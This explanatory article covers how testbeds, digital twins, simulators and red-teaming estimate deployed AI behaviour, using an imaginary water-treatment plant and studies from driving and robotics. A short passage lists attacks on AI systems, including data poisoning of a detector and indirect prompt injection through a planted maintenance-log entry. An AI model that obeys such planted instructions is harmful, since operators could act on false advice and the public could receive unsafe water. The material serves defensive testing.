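# Industrial testbeds, digital twins and red-teaming: approximating how AI systems behave in deployment

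## Why the behaviour of deployed AI systems has to be approximated

Industrial testbeds, digital twins and red-teaming are ways of estimating how an AI system will behave in use before anyone relies on it. A testbed is a laboratory set-up of hardware, software or both, on which engineers can run repeatable experiments. A digital twin is a software model of one particular asset, such as a pump or a whole plant, that is kept up to date with data from that asset, though engineers also use the term more loosely and disagree about its definition. Red-teaming is an organised attempt to make a system fail by acting as an adversary or a careless user would. People use these methods because experimenting on the real system is often dangerous and sometimes impossible.

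An imaginary water-treatment plant supplies a mid-sized town, and its owner has bought two AI systems. One is a learned detector, a program that has learned the patterns of normal running from months of plant records. It raises an alarm when new readings stop fitting those patterns, which may mean that somebody is attacking the plant. The other is an assistant for the operators, built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind ChatGPT. When an operator asks why an alarm went off, the assistant searches manuals, maintenance logs and recent readings and recommends what to do. It is an agent, meaning that the model selects which searches and other software tools to run. It cannot open a valve, but an operator may well open one on its advice.

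Real plants already have something close to this. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant that engineers at two gas power plants use to investigate alarms and emergency shutdowns. It can read plant data but cannot send commands. The utility company Veolia, which manages more than 3,800 drinking-water plants, announced in 2025 that its staff would "co-pilot" water, waste and energy plants through conversation with an AI system. Real attackers also target such plants. Hackers targeted over 100 US water systems in July 2026, according to a US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) figure reported in TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. Some utilities issued boil-water notices and switched to manual operation, according to *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems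 in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026).

Before switching the two systems on, the owner wants to know how many attacks the detector will miss, including kinds that nobody has tried yet, and how often it will raise false alarms. The owner also wants to know whether the assistant will still give sound advice when a sensor is broken or an intruder has written something into the maintenance log, and whether any of the answers will hold in two years, after the plant has replaced its pumps and the vendor has updated the model. These questions are all about in-the-wild behaviour, which is what a system does over time after release, with real users, inputs, attackers and equipment.

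### Why the owner cannot just switch it on and watch

The most obvious risk is physical damage. If a chlorine sensor fails and reads far too low, the assistant may recommend a higher dose, and the overdosed water may leave the plant before anyone samples it. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries issued jointly, urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also warns that false alarms distract operators and lead to further mistakes, and that staff who rely on an AI system for long enough may lose the skill of running the plant without it.

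Rare events are a less obvious obstacle. Suppose the detector makes one decision a minute and wrongly raises an alarm 0.1 per cent of the time. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the operators would get about 526 false alarms a year. If one real attack came each year, at best one alarm in 527 would be genuine. The owner would learn the false-alarm rate within weeks of switching the detector on. Measuring the share of attacks it misses would take much longer, because ten years would produce only ten cases, and some of them would be successful attacks on a town's water supply. Estimating that share sooner requires staging attacks.

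Privacy and secrecy can keep the evidence out of reach even when the system is already running. The two power plants that Fu and Gabriel describe do not let operational data leave the site, and their policies prevent the assistant from exporting usage records. The developers therefore cannot report whether operators respond faster with the assistant or whether the plants run more of the time. Instead, they offer a set of controlled measurements and a replay of one past incident, the shutdown of a unit in October 2025. The assistant traced which conditions in the control program could have triggered the shutdown. A separate analysis of archived readings then showed that the valve had stuck, because its measured position stayed near 97 while the controller ordered it to move from 100 to 40. The replay is a good demonstration, but it covers only one incident, which the developers chose after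 the fact.

Attackers also appear only once there is something to attack, and they change their methods afterwards. *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) summarises research on an Iran-linked group by Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. (PLCs, or programmable logic controllers, are the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves.) In 2023 the group was putting slogans on operators' screens. It has since started rewriting the controllers' programs and faking the values that operators see. One of its servers gained tools for another family of industrial equipment every month from March to June 2026. A detector that passed a test against the 2023 attacks, or even those of March 2026, would have faced different attacks by the summer.

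AI systems still have to be observed after release. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that developers mostly test systems before release in controlled settings, which cannot account for the dynamics of real use. The same model can also give different outputs for the same input. According to the report, monitoring allows people to check that a system works reliably in real conditions, catch unforeseen outputs, and find the unexpected consequences of putting a system into a new or changing context. The report's monitoring categories cover whether the system still functions as intended, service reliability, human factors, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on people.

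At the water plant, monitoring would catch a slow decline in the detector's accuracy as equipment ages, and a habit among operators of ignoring the assistant. Finding out afterwards is good enough for a nuisance alarm or a clumsy answer, which someone can correct the next week, but it doesn't help people who have already drunk unsafe water. The owner needs at least some evidence in advance about irreversible failures, and that evidence has to come from a stand-in.

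### What is inside the plant

Judging how well a test setup approximates an industrial system requires knowing how the real system works. Engineers call the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes operational technology (OT). In its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the basic unit of OT as a control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the level in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a target, called the set point, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or motor, makes the correction, the level changes, and the loop repeats. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process.

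In a treatment plant, the controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC). Supervisory software collects readings from all the PLCs and sends them new set points. Engineers call this software a distributed control system when it runs a single site, and SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) when the equipment is spread over a wide area, like the pipes and pumping stations that carry water to the town. Operators watch and adjust the process on screens called human-machine interfaces, and a database called the historian stores past readings. Some plants add a safety system that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset limit. Engineers often keep it independent of the ordinary controls so that a failure in one does not disable the other.

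Plants also have an office network for email, billing and internet access. NIST advises them to let no traffic pass directly between this network and the control network. They can separate the two with a buffer zone with firewalls, or with a one-way gateway that only lets data out of the control network. This separation often fails in practice. According to ThreatRoundup, the group that Unit 42 followed didn't need a secret software flaw to get in, because anyone could reach the controllers from the internet.

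An AI system's position in this layout determines what it can break. CISA and its partners place predictive models mostly in the operational layers, from field devices up to site-wide supervision, and LLMs mostly in the business layers, where they work on data exported from the plant. The imaginary plant's assistant is in a lower layer, beside the operators. The agencies allow for AI recommendations to operators at that level, but they say LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for OT.

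### Which AI systems, and which threats

Three kinds of AI system are common in this field. The first kind, detectors, classify readings or network traffic as normal or suspicious. Researchers often train and score them on datasets such as SWaT, which was recorded on a water-treatment testbed during both normal operation and attacks. In *A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research*, Alqahtani and Hammoudeh (2026) argue that too few of the available datasets contain traffic from real operations. Many detectors are therefore trained and tested only on substitutes for real operational data.

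Controllers act on the process or propose actions. Some modern PLCs already run small trained models to balance loads or hold a known safe state. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026) describes a more ambitious research design, in which an LLM receives predictions of peak tank levels and the time left before failure, then proposes how much to drain from a tank and for how long. The software around the LLM evaluates each proposal by estimating what would happen if the plant carried it out.

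Tool-using agents, like the plant's assistant, are the hardest of the three to characterise, because they can take a different route to an answer each time. Fu and Gabriel measured this on an early version of their assistant, in which the LLM planned its own searches through a map of the plant's control program. They asked it 40 questions, three times each. The agent made as many as 31 searches and occasionally answered without making any. Across repeat runs of the same question, the overlap in what it retrieved averaged 0.61, where 1 means identical. Testing with one run per question would have shown only one of several possible behaviours. Fu and Gabriel then replaced the agent's planning with fixed search plans, which raised the overlap to 1.

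An attacker has four main ways to turn such systems against the plant:

- Falsified sensor data: the attacker alters readings, or replays old ones, so that controllers, operators and the detector all work from a false picture.
- Adversarial examples: the attacker crafts an input, often by very small changes, so that a model misclassifies it.
- Data poisoning: the attacker slips corrupted records into the training data, for instance so that the detector comes to treat the traces of an attack as normal.
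- Indirect prompt injection: the attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a maintenance log, and the agent follows them as if the operator had typed them.

An attacker can also combine faked readings with a planted log entry. The readings could hide a change to the process while the log entry steers the assistant towards a harmless explanation, and separate tests of the detector and the assistant would miss the combination. It therefore matters what a tester counts as the system under test, meaning the model, detector, controller or agent in question together with whatever surrounding software the test includes.

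### The ways of testing, side by side

People use the names of the test methods loosely, and "sandbox" has come to cover nearly all of them. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) separates the methods by what each one holds fixed and what evidence it produces. The table below follows that scheme, adds the red-team exercise, and applies each method to the water plant.

| Method | At the water plant | What it holds fixed | Evidence it yields |
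|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Score the detector on a public set of labelled readings | Data, task and scoring rule | Scores that allow comparison between detectors |
| Simulator | Run a controller against a program that computes flows and tank levels | A model of the world | Records of many repeatable runs, dangerous ones included |
| Testbed | Build a small treatment line in a laboratory | Equipment, software and their configuration | Logs and measurements from repeatable experiments |
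| Cyber range | Copy the plant's network in isolation and attack it | The network and the barrier around it | Attack traces, captured traffic, the defenders' responses |
| Hardware-in-the-loop rig | Wire a real PLC to a simulated tank | The connection between device and simulation, and its timing | Delays, interface faults, the device's response to failures |
| Digital twin | Keep a model of this plant in step with its data | The model and its data link to one asset | Replays of past operation, what-if analyses, signs of drift |
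| Red-team exercise | Have people or programs try to mislead the assistant | The target and the attackers' goals, access and budget | Attacks that worked, attacks that failed, how staff recovered |
| Regulatory sandbox | Run a limited trial under a regulator's supervision | The legal terms and the supervision | Approvals, reports, risk assessments |

The rows overlap. A red-team exercise is an activity and needs somewhere to happen, which could be a cyber range, a testbed or, with great care, the plant itself. A laboratory that connects a real PLC to a digital twin belongs in two rows. The regulatory sandbox differs from the others because it can produce many approvals without any technical measurements.

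CISA and its partners recommend that operators test first on infrastructure built for testing, where a crude copy allows quick repetition, then on more realistic systems outside production, including hardware-in-the-loop rigs, and only then in the live plant. Singh and colleagues describe a similar sequence but do not treat later steps as replacements for earlier ones. Each step drops a different simplifying assumption, so a high benchmark score is no evidence about timing faults in a real PLC, nor does a supervised trial without attacks show how the system would behave under attack. The value of a result depends on fidelity (how closely the test reproduces the deployment features relevant to the claim), coverage (the share of relevant situations, faults and attacks it includes) and transfer (how far the result also holds in deployment).

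A small test can mislead even when it uses the real material. Before settling on their final design, Fu and Gabriel had an image-reading AI model reconstruct a plant's control program from a 6,979-page printout. On a sample of 100 pages, 75 per cent of the equations it extracted were exactly right, but over the whole document only 36 per cent were. The share of correct connections between components rose, from 41 per cent in the sample to 51 per cent overall. The output from individual pages had looked plausible enough to suggest that the method would scale, and the developers discovered the problem only when they processed the whole document.

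## What a test result allows one to conclude about the deployed system

Suppose the owner of the imaginary water plant pays a laboratory to test the attack detector. The laboratory builds a small treatment line, stages 60 attacks on it, and reports that the detector raised an alarm within ten minutes in 57 of them. This result establishes that one version of the detector caught 57 particular attacks out of 60, on particular equipment, under one scoring rule. To conclude that the detector will catch 95 per cent of attacks on the town's plant, the owner needs further premises, any of which could be false.

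Singh and colleagues recommend writing test results in a form that keeps the finding and the conclusion apart. The finding is that a given system had property P in a given test environment, over the scenarios that the testers actually ran, under listed assumptions and with a stated uncertainty. The conclusion is a separate deployment claim, D, and the finding supports it only as far as the assumptions justify. They group the assumptions under six headings, which they picture as filters between the evidence and the claim. For the detector, the six amount to these premises:

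- Fidelity: the laboratory line reproduces whatever decides if the detector works. This fails if the laboratory's tank fills in minutes and the town's reservoir takes hours, because an attack that causes a sharp jump in one may cause a slow drift in the other.
- Coverage: the 60 attacks include the kinds that the plant will face. If the testers launched all of them from one hijacked controller, they have learned little about an intruder who falsifies readings elsewhere on the network.
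- Observability: the testers can see what really happened. If they read the tank level from the same sensor that the attacker is faking, they will record some overflowing tanks as safe.
- Containment: the testers know what limited the harm during the test, and whether the same limits exist at the plant. An absence of chlorine overdoses means little if the testers had disconnected the chlorine pump.
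- Transfer: what held in the laboratory also holds at the plant, with its own pumps, staff and water, and continues to hold as they change.
- Governance: somebody with the authority to refuse reviews the full record before the owner relies on it. Otherwise "57 of 60 attacks launched from one controller" can turn into "95 per cent of attacks" in a sales brochure.

A further difficulty is that the same success fits many descriptions. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but fits equally well the hypothesis that they are "grue", meaning green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The two hypotheses differ only about emeralds that no one has examined yet. Similarly, the 57 alarms fit both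 "this detector notices attacks on water plants" and "this detector notices sudden jumps in tank level". Another 600 attacks that all cause jumps would not help to decide between the two, but a single attack without a jump might.

### How much a run without failures proves

When a system passes every trial in a test, a standard calculation gives an upper bound on its failure rate. Suppose the system fails with the same probability p on every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5 per cent, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is approximately 3/n.

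By this rule, 3,000 trials without a failure put an upper bound of about 0.1 per cent on the failure rate. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million such trials. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, a system that makes one decision a minute would still interrupt the plant's operators about ten times a week.

The rule also assumes that trials are independent, and this assumption is easy to violate. For the detector, 3,000 consecutive decisions take 50 hours. Readings barely change from one minute to the next, and all 50 hours may have been dry, so the owner learns almost nothing about heavy rain from a clean run. The same problem arises when testers generate scenarios by varying a few originals. If they make 100 slight variants of each of 30 attacks, and the variants of an attack always succeed or fail together, they have only 30 independent trials, and the bound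 is about 10 per cent.

Unrepresentative trials are a more serious problem, because running more of them doesn't help. Suppose the test left out a kind of situation that makes up 2 per cent of those the plant will meet. The 3,000 clean trials bound the failure rate at 0.1 per cent in the other 98 per cent of situations but put no limit on it in the missing 2 per cent. If the system always fails there, its overall failure rate could be 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 100, or about 2.1 per cent, which is 21 times the calculated bound. Even three million clean trials drawn from the same situations would leave a possible failure rate of 2 per cent.

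Even the 2 per cent figure is too optimistic when the system faces attackers, because it assumes that situations occur at some natural frequency, as rainstorms do. An attacker who discovers which attack the detector misses can use it every time. If the detector catches every attack a tester chose, that result therefore puts no bound on the share of real attacks that will succeed.

For these reasons, the number of scenarios is a poor measure of coverage. Singh and colleagues prefer a test that shows which hazards remain untried after N scenarios to a success rate over 10N loosely specified ones. With the first, the owner at least knows where the missing 2 per cent might be.

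### Simulated and real driving

Engineers call the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one the reality gap. The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out that researchers use "fidelity", "realism" and "validity" inconsistently and with overlapping meanings. Driving research is still a good source of evidence on whether simulated results transfer to the real world, because a team can run the same scenario in a simulator and on a track and compare the results.

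Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with a full-size car. They used laser scans and photographs to build a detailed 3D model of part of a test site in California, which they call a digital twin in the looser sense of a one-off copy. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian steps out, hesitates in the road and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. They simulated 1,294 combinations. In about 2 per cent of these runs, the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which they counted as unsafe.

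The team then picked seven combinations to try on the real track, with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. In simulation, two had been unsafe, three had been safe but close to unsafe combinations, and two had been comfortably safe. Eight of the 23 track runs used the combinations that had been unsafe in simulation. Five of those eight were unsafe on the track, and in one of the five the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs that used the other combinations, 14 were safe.

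This is good evidence that simulation can help a team decide what to try on a track, where setup alone took eight people half a day. It is much weaker evidence about how often a simulated result will hold. Five out of eight is compatible with a true rate of about 24 to 91 per cent even if the eight runs were independent, and they came from only two combinations of settings.

Only one of the safe combinations gave a surprising result on the track. In simulation, the car had stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, a wider margin than in one of the two "comfortably safe" cases. On the track, it came within 1.94 metres on the first run, then stayed 6.36 and 5.73 metres away on the next two. The team had classed this combination as marginal because similar settings had produced unsafe runs, and that classification was a better warning than the simulated distance.

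Fremont and colleagues also checked whether the simulator was consistent. They simulated each of four track runs five more times, using the pedestrian timings recorded on the track, and measured the largest gap between the car's paths on a scale that combines metres and seconds. Simulated paths differed from each other by 1.1 to 3.7 on average, and from the real path by 5.1 to 10.9. The simulated car tended to turn more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope badly. A tester who only repeated the simulation would have seen the same sharp turn each time and had no reason to doubt it. This is why Singh and colleagues insist on treating reproducibility and transfer as separate matters, each with its own evidence.

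### Why fidelity depends on the claim

Fremont's team listed likely causes of the gap, such as sensor data, vehicle dynamics and timing, but could not cleanly separate them. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, got further by replacing the simulated parts with real ones in stages. They used a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor, on indoor tracks with obstacles. The first set-up was fully simulated. In the second, the real car drove while its software received simulated sensor data. In the third, called mixed reality, the team inserted computer-drawn objects into the real sensor data. The fourth was fully real.

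The two driving systems tested were an end-to-end neural network, which turns camera images directly into steering and throttle commands, and a modular system, which has separate parts for detecting obstacles from depth data, planning a path and controlling the car. Both completed an easy course in every set-up. On harder tests, the results differed between set-ups. The table gives the number of runs that ended with the car colliding or leaving its lane.

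| System and test | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, harder course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, harder course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Pure simulation was wrong in every row, and in both directions. The modular system had no failures in eight simulated runs but failed four of its eight real ones. The end-to-end system looked unsafe in simulation on a course that the real car completed every time. If the modular system's simulated runs had been representative, they would have bounded its failure rate at about 31 per cent, below the 50 per cent observed on the real car. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few trials.)

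The numbers of runs are small, but in the modular system the team traced the cause to the simulator, which had been supplying cleaner sensor data than the real sensor did. When they bypassed the obstacle detector and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, the car completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, and the typical gap between the simulated and real paths shrank from 1.37 metres to 0.25.

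The simulator supported the claim that the planner and controls could steer round obstacles whose positions they already had, but not the claim that the whole car would avoid obstacles. Even the first claim needs qualifying, because given identical commands, the simulated car turned left on a radius 45 per cent smaller than the real car's, and right on a radius about 14 per cent smaller. The team suspects that whoever calibrated the model used right turns.

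Asking whether a simulator is realistic is therefore not very useful unless one specifies the claim being tested. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), on artificial rain in tests of driving sensors, replaces that question with two better ones: whether the gap between simulated and real conditions can be measured, and whether it changes the conclusion of the test. Setting the sprinklers to the right rainfall rate answers neither question, because what matters is how the rain affects the car's perception. At the water plant, a crude model of the pipes may be enough to check that the detector's software keeps up with the incoming data, but checking whether it detects a slow leak would take a model that reproduces slow changes accurately.

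Mixed reality matched the real results far better than the other stand-ins did, partly because it used the real car in the real room, with the room's own light and background. That also limits its coverage, because a team can't use it to test a place they have no access to.

### Getting the order right and the numbers wrong

Robotics researchers often ask only that a simulator rank competing policies correctly. A policy is a learned program that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into a robot's movements. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) tested eight variants of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both on real robots and in a simulator that generates video of what would happen next. The simulator ranked the variants accurately but predicted success rates that were too low.

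Other teams have found much the same. *DREAM* (2026) rebuilt real scenes in simulation and compared three types of policy on two tasks. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.98 on one task and 0.99 on the other, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Yet simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in all but one case. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports strong correlations, on four tasks, but its simulated scores were slightly too high. Because the error can go either way, adding a standard allowance can't correct for it.

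A test that ranks detectors correctly but gets their miss rates wrong is still enough for the owner of the water plant to choose between two of them. To decide whether either is good enough to switch on, the owner needs the actual miss rates, which a correlation of 0.99 doesn't provide.

Even the ranking of robot policies becomes unreliable when conditions change. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five policies in three existing simulators and on real robots, using nine tabletop tasks such as picking up objects and opening things. The researchers ran 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones, varying the lighting and image quality, the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction, and the object the robot had to handle. The rank correlation between simulated and real results, which is 1 when the two orders are identical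 and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70 for the three simulators.

Average correlations can conceal large differences between test conditions. The simulator VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in their real-world order when the researchers changed the instructions (a correlation of 1.0), but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when they changed the visual conditions (0.0). In the visual test, the policy that did best on the real robot came fourth in simulation, and the one that came second in simulation did worst on the real robot. With only five policies, swapping two neighbours shifts the correlation by 0.1, so small differences between simulators don't mean much, but the difference between 1.0 and 0.0 does. Someone who had validated VLA-Arena on reworded instructions and then used it to choose a robot for a badly lit warehouse would have had no warning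 that its ranking was unreliable there.

The same study compared what made the policies fail. On real robots, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changes of layout. In VLA-Arena the order was reversed, and layout changes had by far the largest effect. A developer relying on VLA-Arena would have worked on the wrong weakness. REALM, the simulator with the best average ranking, was also the only one that reproduced the real pattern of weaknesses.

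Briefly training the policies on data from REALM raised REALM's average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.88. But this training changes the policies, so the result describes the retrained versions. It bears on deployment only if people will use those versions, or if someone shows that the retraining made no important difference.

A more direct remedy is to measure the simulator's error and subtract it. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) presents SureSim, a method that combines many simulated trials with a few that researchers run both in simulation and on the real robot. In outline, the corrected estimate is the average result over all the simulated trials, plus the average difference between real and simulated results in the paired ones. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 per cent of 10,000 simulated trials, and that in 50 paired trials its real success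 rate is 10 percentage points lower than its simulated one. The corrected estimate is then 70 per cent, and its uncertainty comes mostly from the 50 pairs. The method saves many real trials if the simulator is usually right about individual cases, because the pairs then give a precise estimate of its error, but it saves very few if the simulator is right only on average.

The method produces a confidence interval for real performance, which none of the correlations above can do, but it needs real trials that are representative of deployment. The water plant's owner could probably arrange 50 harmless sensor faults on the live plant and pair them with simulated ones. No one would stage real attempts to poison the town, so the method has no real trials to use for the failures the owner most wants to prevent.

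### The weakest-link rule

A real test is usually strong in some respects and weak in others, so somebody has to decide what the mixture supports. Singh and colleagues propose a rule for this. They divide test evidence into 15 dimensions, among them timing fidelity, network realism, reproducibility and evidence of transfer from simulation to reality. For a given claim, they grade each dimension as Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong. The claim as a whole can then be no better than the worst of the dimensions it needs:

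E(D) = min e(d), taken over every dimension d that is necessary to claim D

Here e(d) is the grade of the evidence on one dimension and E(D) is the highest grade that the deployment claim D can have.

The first worked case is the claim that a driving system will be safe on real roads because it does well in CARLA, a widely used simulator of city traffic. The ability to control and reuse scenarios is graded Strong. The fidelity of the simulated sensors and surroundings is Moderate, and reproducibility is also Moderate because software versions and assets may be incomplete. Timing is Weak because nobody has measured it on the car's own hardware, and transfer is Weak because nobody has compared the results with real driving. The road-safety claim is therefore Weak. On the same evidence, a narrower claim that only describes how the system behaved in the recorded simulations can be Strong.

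Another of their cases is an agent that completes tasks on WebArena, a set of self-hosted copies of websites, and ToolSandbox, a collection of simulated software tools. The claim is that the agent would be safe to use on people's real accounts. Complete logs and fixed versions of the tasks earn Strong grades for observability and reproducibility. If the tests included no hidden malicious instructions and no irreversible actions, the evidence on attacks and on real consequences is Weak. Evidence that permission controls would restrain the agent on real accounts is Absent, so the claim as a whole is also graded Absent. Running a thousand more tasks would not change that grade. The owner of the accounts can conclude only that the agent completes these tasks with these simulated tools.

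Singh and colleagues also apply the rule to a water testbed, where transfer is again the bottleneck, along with the range of attacks. They assigned all of these grades themselves, so the cases show how the rule works but are not evidence that two reviewers would reach the same grades.

The analyst decides which dimensions are necessary, so in the driving case, removing timing and transfer from the list would raise the claim from Weak to Moderate without any new tests. Singh and colleagues respond that safety standards settle much of the choice. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 make timing, fidelity and scenario coverage central, so an analyst can't quietly drop them. This is a fair answer for timing but a poor one for transfer, because their own chart shows no standard that covers transfer from simulation to reality. The standards on that chart would therefore not stop a carmaker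 with good timing measurements from leaving transfer off the list and claiming a Moderate grade.

Another objection to using a single grade comes from earlier work on the credibility of simulations. In 2008 Steve Blattnig and colleagues at NASA also scored simulations on several factors, but they kept the scores separate. A single grade loses information, because a claim with one Weak dimension gets the same grade as a claim with ten. Singh and colleagues defend the minimum as a cap on one stated claim, which also identifies the dimension that has to improve before the claim can get stronger. The minimum also avoids the worst fault of an average, which would let excellent logging make up for missing evidence of transfer. The sensible practice is to publish all the grades and use the minimum only to reject claims that go too far.

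Passing the veto is still no guarantee. Confidence in the weakest premise is only an upper limit on confidence in the whole argument, and several moderate doubts can leave the true figure well below it. Suppose the owner is 90 per cent sure of each of the six premises about the detector. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent.

Reynolds adds that separate pieces of good evidence may not form a chain. Sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) because the tools looked up real documents before answering. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17 per cent of queries. The advertising had treated evidence about how the tools worked as if it settled how accurate their answers were. To catch such gaps, Reynolds recommends checking whether two studies examined the same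 thing and match in population, conditions, measured outcome and period.

Suppose one study finds that the water plant's assistant gives sound advice on 95 per cent of questions about the manuals, and another finds that operators catch 90 per cent of bad advice. Multiplying the two error rates gives an estimate that 0.5 per cent of answers will mislead an operator, but this assumes that operators catch the assistant's real mistakes as often as they caught the mistakes in the study. They may catch fewer if the researchers wrote the bad advice themselves, perhaps for a quiet training session, because the assistant's own mistakes may be more plausible and may come during an emergency. To justify the estimate, researchers would have to show operators the assistant's actual errors, under the conditions in which they would meet them, and count how many they catch.

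## How industrial testbeds are built

Testbed builders first have to decide what they want to learn, because that determines which parts must be real. Pramadi, Spyridopoulos and Kumar (2026), in *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments*, wanted to study how intruders get from an office computer to the factory floor, so they reproduced the office network in detail and used a ready-made simulation of the factory.

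They also planned a check for every design decision, following the V-model from software engineering. The checks confirm that the requirements match what researchers will use the testbed for, that the network layout allows the planned attacks, and that each component works and leaves usable records. Without them, a team may stage an attack and find out afterwards that nothing recorded it.

### The process, its controls and its networks

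Builders can install real tanks and pumps, or calculate what tanks and pumps would do. The simplest model of a tank only keeps track of the volume of water:

h(t + Δt) = h(t) + Δt × (Q_in − Q_out) / A

Here h is the water level, Δt is the time step, Q_in and Q_out are the flows in and out, and A is the floor area of the tank. If a tank with a floor area of 50 square metres takes in 20 litres a second and loses 15, its level rises by 0.1 millimetres every second. A simulator repeats this calculation with the current pump and valve settings and sends each new level to the controller. The equation leaves out sensor noise, sticking valves and worn pumps, so the builders have to add whichever of these matter to the claim.

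For the controllers, builders can buy real PLCs, use free software that runs the same kind of control program, or write short scripts that imitate a controller's decisions. A script can stop a pump when a tank is full, but it doesn't contain a manufacturer's firmware (the device's built-in software), so builders can't use it to test attacks on that firmware. They then add operator screens, supervisory software and a historian.

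A testbed also needs a plant's networks, including firewalls between the office and the control room, and the protocols, or message formats, that industrial devices use. Modbus, a common protocol, lets one device read or change numbers stored in another. *ICS-SimLab* (Brown, Pham and colleagues, 2025) points out that Modbus neither encrypts messages nor checks whether the sender has permission. A realistic testbed has to keep these weaknesses because attackers rely on them.

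### Ordinary activity, staged attacks and records

A detector has to distinguish attacks from ordinary activity, so the testbed needs ordinary activity, such as pumps starting and stopping, engineers logging in for maintenance, and office staff sending emails. In a testbed where nothing normally happens, a detector could catch every attack by raising an alarm whenever anything changes, but it would be useless in a real plant.

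Next, the testers compile a library of attacks and faults. For each attack, the testers specify which sensor or device it affects, the state of the plant when it starts, the false value or command, and the intended effect. Faults, such as a stuck valve, are needed to test whether the detector mistakes breakdowns for attacks and whether the assistant gives bad advice when a sensor fails.

The testers record process readings, network traffic and the ground truth, a separate log of what they did and when. This log is one of the main advantages of a testbed over a real plant, where people often must guess when an attack or fault began. Pramadi and colleagues put a traffic sensor in each part of their simulated company and collected the records over a separate network. They also checked that the attack techniques left visible evidence.

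Even a correctly labelled recording can contain unintended patterns that make attacks easy for a learning program to pick out. A detector can then score well without having learned anything about attacks in general. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) reports such patterns in earlier recordings from small testbeds at Mississippi State University.

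The last parts are interlocks, isolation and a way to reset the testbed. An interlock is a simple safeguard that acts regardless of what the controllers order, such as a float switch that cuts power to a pump when a tank is nearly full. Testers need to log every time it acts, or they may credit an AI controller with preventing an overflow that the switch prevented. Isolation keeps attacks inside the testbed, although it sometimes fails. Pramadi and colleagues included an imitation internet, with its own web and email services, so that simulated staff and attackers had something to connect to. Resetting returns the testbed to a known state between runs. With software, this can mean reloading stored files, but a physical plant may take hours to refill its tanks and settle.

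### SWaT, a small working treatment plant

SWaT, short for Secure Water Treatment, is a physical testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The university's cybersecurity research centre, iTrust, built it with funding from Singapore's Ministry of Defence and guidance from the national water agency. It opened in March 2015, according to iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*. The plant treats about 19 litres of water a minute, in six stages:

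1. A tank takes in raw water.
2. Pumps add chemicals to disinfect the water and adjust its acidity.
3. Ultrafiltration membranes remove solid particles and bacteria.
4. Ultraviolet lamps destroy leftover chlorine, which would damage the membranes in the next stage.
5. Reverse osmosis, which forces water through much finer membranes, removes dissolved impurities.
6. Tanks store the clean water and the rejected water, and a pump uses the rejected water to wash the ultrafiltration membranes.

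Each stage has its own commercial Allen-Bradley PLC. One network carries signals between the PLCs and their sensors, pumps and valves. Another connects all six PLCs to the supervisory computer. Because water flows from stage to stage, a disturbance in one can cause problems in the next.

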